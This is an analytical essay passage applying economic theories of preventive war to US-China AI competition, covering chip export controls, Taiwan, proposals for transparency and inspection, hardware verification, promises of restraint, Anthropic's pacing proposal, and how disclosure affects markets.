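Copeland studied 40 crises and wars between 1790 and 1991 and claims support for the theory in 86.7% of the relevant cases. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer, points out that this sample leaves out great powers that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96. If many states lost trade without fighting, counting them would make the theory's success rate much lower. Copeland accepts that nobody can measure leaders' expectations accurately and relies on historical documents instead.

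The theory may also help explain why some rising states go to war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that standard bargaining models predict that rising states will avoid war because they gain by waiting, yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War. A state whose rise depends on supplies that its rivals control may not expect to keep rising.

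### Chip controls and Taiwan

China's access to advanced chips is the obvious modern parallel. City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy*, a review of a later book by Copeland, applies the theory to modern China, among other cases. American controls since October 2022 have limited which chips China can buy, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad.

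A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese and other restricted users from getting around existing controls.

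Frequent policy changes make future access hard to predict. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the system, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. A Chinese company therefore has reason to buy when it can. If it rents computing time, it can train a model sooner and keep the result, since it can't store the computing time itself.

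A firm expectation of losing access to overseas computing may raise the risk of war more than an uncertain one. The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas computing entirely. Copeland's theory implies that Chinese leaders would become more willing to fight if they thought such delays would give the United States a decisive advantage. Uncertainty about the rule's enforcement could restrain them by leaving some hope of continued access.

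Controls could also reduce the danger by slowing China down. In Bas and Coe's model, the leading state attacks if its rival's yearly chance of catching up is above about 11%. If controls cut that chance from 15% to 8%, the leader no longer has a reason to attack. So the same controls weaken America's motive for preventive war but may strengthen China's. The net effect depends on which country was closer to attacking, and on whether China can find other suppliers or develop its own.

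Taiwan makes the problem harder because it manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* notes that both the United States and China depend on this industry. Richard Maass, another reviewer of Copeland's book, observes that most of the wars it covers arose when great powers competed for a region that both considered vital to their growth. That description fits Taiwan better than a simple quarrel between two trading partners does.

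Dependence can also discourage an attack. Suppose Taiwanese chips are worth 10 units a year to China and a war would end the supply. If export controls have already reduced that value to 2, China has 8 less to lose each year by fighting. *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (Pottinger, 2023) considers restricting chipmaking equipment and design tools to prolong China's reliance on imported chips, though this could be costly for the United States. This reliance deters an attack only if China can still buy the chips, which the November rule makes harder by restricting computing power itself.

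The Council on Foreign Relations also examines whether China's reliance on Taiwanese chips could prevent a war, and notes that Chinese chipmakers still depend heavily on foreign technology. But chips may matter less to whether China invades than the debate suggests. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) calls the island's chip industry a weak incentive for an invasion, and Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before the island made advanced chips. If China's leaders would fight mainly over sovereignty, neither cutting off China's chip supply nor preserving it would change their decision much.

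Stockpiles could make war more or less likely. A country with two years' supply of chips and minerals has less to fear from an embargo and so less reason to fight over one. But it could also endure a blockade for longer, which makes starting a war less risky. A rival that sees the stockpile growing can't easily tell whether the owner is preparing for an embargo or an attack.

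## Whether more information would lower the danger

If states strike and investors withdraw because of unpredictability, better information should calm them. If they are reacting to an expected shift in power or fall in profits, information might change nothing, or it might show a government exactly what it has to fear. Proposals to make AI development more open, easier to inspect or slower are therefore a useful test of the claim that unpredictability causes the danger.

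### Faster and more open development

Sarah Kreps's argument for a faster and more transparent race, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the ambiguous period before it will be long unless development speeds up. It also assumes that governments and companies can judge each other's progress from published test results and the scale of computing, even if they can't see how a rival's model works. Finally, it assumes that they use AGI mainly to forecast the consequences of sanctions, blockades and other moves.

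Kreps imagines separate forecasting systems, built by governments and companies, that follow the same rules for testing and for presenting results. Two rivals that studied a planned blockade with such systems might see similar odds of escalation. In the strike-or-wait game, peace is easier to keep when both sides rely on the same estimate, so shared forecasts could help even if they were no more accurate than today's. But governments would have to exchange their results, and one that was planning an attack would have little reason to do so honestly.

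Kreps acknowledges that openness is also a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it. She suggests small steps that each side can verify. Suppose a state would lose 10 units by revealing everything while its rival revealed nothing. If the two reveal a tenth at a time, and each stops when the other does, a state whose rival cheats loses only 1 unit.

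Speed shortens the dangerous period but may make each year of it riskier. If the chance of war is 1% a year for 20 years, the total chance is about 18%. Cutting the period to five years lowers the total only if the yearly chance stays below about 4%.

### Speed as a source of accidents

Miles Brundage expects speed to raise the risk greatly. In the same collection, he writes that outside testers now typically get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held finished models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do.

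He fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other before people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market flash crash. He also fears that leaders will have no time to adapt. The superpowers took years to develop stable deterrence and regular contact between their armed forces, while AI could change the military situation within weeks or months.

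More openness would prevent only some of these crises, because two governments could know each other's systems well and still not know how those systems would interact in a fight. Brundage also wants more transparency, so he and Kreps disagree mainly about pace.

Events in 2026 support Brundage's view on timing, and Kreps's estimate of 15 to 30 years now looks too long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

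A shorter wait for AGI would fit Kreps's argument if openness came with it. So far, AI has advanced at the speed she wanted, but with only part of the transparency. Companies publish some of the signals she has in mind, including Anthropic's figures on its own engineers. But Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models internal, and they withheld the details of the flaws they found in cryptography.

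The evidence on cutting corners is mixed. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Competition evidently hasn't forced the company to move as fast as it can. This evidence doesn't test Brundage's predictions about war, because no government has yet openly attacked another to stop its progress towards AGI.

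### A line for reporting accidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

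Suppose an American AI system breaks into Chinese military networks, and Chinese leaders see a 40% chance that an attack has begun. In the strike-or-wait game, a state with exposed forces strikes once that chance exceeds one third. Suppose also that the United States always sends a warning after an accident, but would send a false warning in half of its attacks. A warning then lowers the chance of an attack to 25%, and China waits. If the United States would send a false warning in every attack, a warning is useless because the chance stays at 40%.

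The channel could also make silence more dangerous. If China expects a warning after every accident, it will take silence as proof of an attack, even when the American company hasn't noticed what its system did.

### Openness that invites attack

Transparency can remove uncertainty that was preventing a war. In Bas and Coe's model, a state does not attack a ten-year programme if it is hidden, but does attack if it can see that the programme is a year from success. Transparency can also show an attacker where to strike.

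Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Brundage cites, treats a similar problem as the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but what they see may help the state's rivals defeat it. Iraq had reason to worry about this in the 1990s, when American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

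Inspections could reassure a government about its rival, but they could also make a preventive attack more likely, as the earlier example shows. In that example, the government would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive advantage and 25 by attacking. If an attack would work half the time, attacking makes sense only when the rival has more than a 50% chance of gaining the advantage. If inspections reveal the rival's most important sites and raise the attack's chance of success to 90%, that threshold falls to about 28%.

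A government that puts the rival's chance at 40% would therefore hold back before the inspections. Afterwards it would attack unless the findings lowered its estimate below 28%, so inspections that only partly reassured it could lead to an attack that would not have happened without them.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors would need to examine them closely. AI is also spreading through much of the economy and the armed forces, so a close examination would expose far more than the activity being inspected. International inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but to inspect a general-purpose AI model properly, they might need its algorithms, its training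 data and details of how the armed forces use it.

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose making military systems easier to recognise through an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree on distinct hardware, watermarks or safety procedures for military AI. Governments have separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground.

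Companies might join a watermarking scheme to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. But a watermark only identifies systems whose owners have agreed to mark them, so a state that wanted to cheat could leave a military system unmarked. Vaynman and Volpe themselves expect that armed forces could convert some civilian AI to military use within hours.

### Counting chips

It may be easier to check how much computing a country uses than what its models can do. Brundage points out that only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and that large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity. Because a chip can do a limited number of calculations a second, a country could account for all but a small amount of its computing (the "dark compute").

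Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and accounts for 95% of their working time. The remaining 5% is equivalent to 50,000 chips running full time, enough to secretly complete in six months a training run that would take 100,000 chips three months. Better algorithms would shorten that time, so an amount of unaccounted-for compute that was harmless one year could be dangerous the next. Brundage also warns that a company may use data centres in another country, and that counting chips would become harder if China built a separate supply chain.

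A more ambitious proposal is to put the checks inside the chips. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would use an extra processor, sealed in with the AI chip, to prove what the chip had done or to block certain uses. It could confirm that a data centre was complying with a limit without revealing everything else the centre did, which would ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Rivals would first have to trust the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Part III* of their study of these devices that the two sides could design it together, or that each side could supply its own and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. International staff would watch the factories, keep a register of chips and test a random sample.

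Testing one device in a thousand would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices, but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. The smaller batch still matters because Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Someone would also have to keep track of the chips already in use that lack the extra processor.

Brundage suggests that countries that break the rules could lose access to new chips or even have their existing ones switched off remotely. But a government might fear that its rival could use such a switch as a weapon in a crisis.

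### Promises not to exploit a lead

Knowing what a rival's AI can do doesn't tell a country how the rival will use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use an AI lead to threaten their survival. This is a commitment problem because even sincere leaders may be replaced, or may change their minds once they have overwhelming power.

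States usually show good faith by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would avoid. This works poorly here because an aggressive state that expects a decisive advantage has even more reason than a peaceful one to prevent an early attack. It would make the same sacrifice and break its promise later.

Patell and Guest see more promise in having a state put up something it can recover only by keeping its word, such as assets in escrow. But whatever it put up would have to be worth more than an aggressive state expected to gain by breaking its promise. The United States could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help threaten another country, but developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need to know that no secret model lacked the restriction. Hardware that could enforce limits on AI may take several years to develop.

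A rival's doubts make modest promises more useful. The rival will fear for its survival only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it aggressively. If it puts the chances of these at 70%, 70% and 60%, each assuming the ones before it, the overall chance is about 29%. That is above the 25% that would justify a fully effective attack in the earlier example. A promise that lowers the last chance to 50% brings the overall chance down to 24.5%, so the rival no longer has enough reason to attack.

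If the rival were certain of the first two beliefs, the promise would have to lower the last probability from 60% to below 25%. Openness about a breakthrough could therefore remove the rival's doubts about the technology, making reassurance harder and an attack more likely.

A promise might not have to last forever, since Patell and Guest note that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. They also cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. The actions of American companies may therefore affect how China judges the US government's promises.

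### Waiting before using a stronger model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes laws to limit how quickly AI can speed up its own development. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) says the difference reflects pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström considers 14 days far too short.

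The delays would be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These are medians of very uncertain estimates.

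If a company waits before building on a model, outside testers have more time to find problems. Anthropic already works with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and these evaluators could check whether the company keeps its promise. Chinese officials would still have to trust people inside an American company. They could also see the wait as a brief pause in a race the United States still intends to win, because Amodei says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first and favours keeping export controls.

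Waiting periods would help mainly by giving everyone more time, because a rival could know when a wait would end and still fear what came next. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and will therefore probably require an international agreement.

### Disclosure in markets

Companies can release news about AI all at once or in stages. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and will be worth either $140 or $60 once investors know how good its new model is. If the company reveals everything at once, the shares have an even chance of suddenly falling $40.

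Suppose the company first publishes early test results that move the chance of success to either 75% or 25%. The share price goes to $120 or $80, and later to $140 or $60. It is just as likely as before to end at $60, but the chance of a sudden fall of more than $30 drops from one in two to one in eight. When such a fall does happen, it is larger than before, because good early results prove misleading and the price drops from $120 to $60. Staged release can therefore protect indebted investors from many sudden losses without making the company more valuable.

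Central banks have also found that early warnings can bring a reaction forward. In May 2013 Bernanke, by then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the bank might soon slow its bond purchases. Ten-year US government bond yields rose from about 2% to about 3% by September, and investors pulled money out of several emerging economies. When the Federal Reserve announced in December that it would start reducing its purchases in January 2014, yields moved much less than they had after the warning.

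Disclosure seems to calm investors most when they believe it and someone is ready to cover the losses. In May 2009 American regulators published the results of stress tests on 19 large banks. Ten of the banks needed about $75 billion in new capital between them. The economists Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino found that investors had mostly worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but still learned from the size of the shortfalls. The results helped restore confidence, though the government had also promised capital to banks that couldn't raise it themselves. In July 2010 Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test, and by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

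AI companies may be unable to give investors the details they want. After the cryptography announcement, naming the weak encryption methods would have helped investors identify safe assets, but it could also have helped attackers.

Investors reacted better to news about safety measures in at least one case. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after it announced its training delay and waiting period, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, which cites Reuters. Investors may have felt less uncertain, or expected the measures to prevent costly accidents or stricter laws. The shares had also fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery already under way.

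The date of disclosure can matter as much as its content to firms deciding whether to build. Waiting for news is worthwhile only if it will arrive soon, so a promise to publish important AI test results next year could delay projects that firms would have started if they had expected a longer wait. If the results came out today, firms would have no reason to wait for them, but some would cancel projects that they now expected to lose money.
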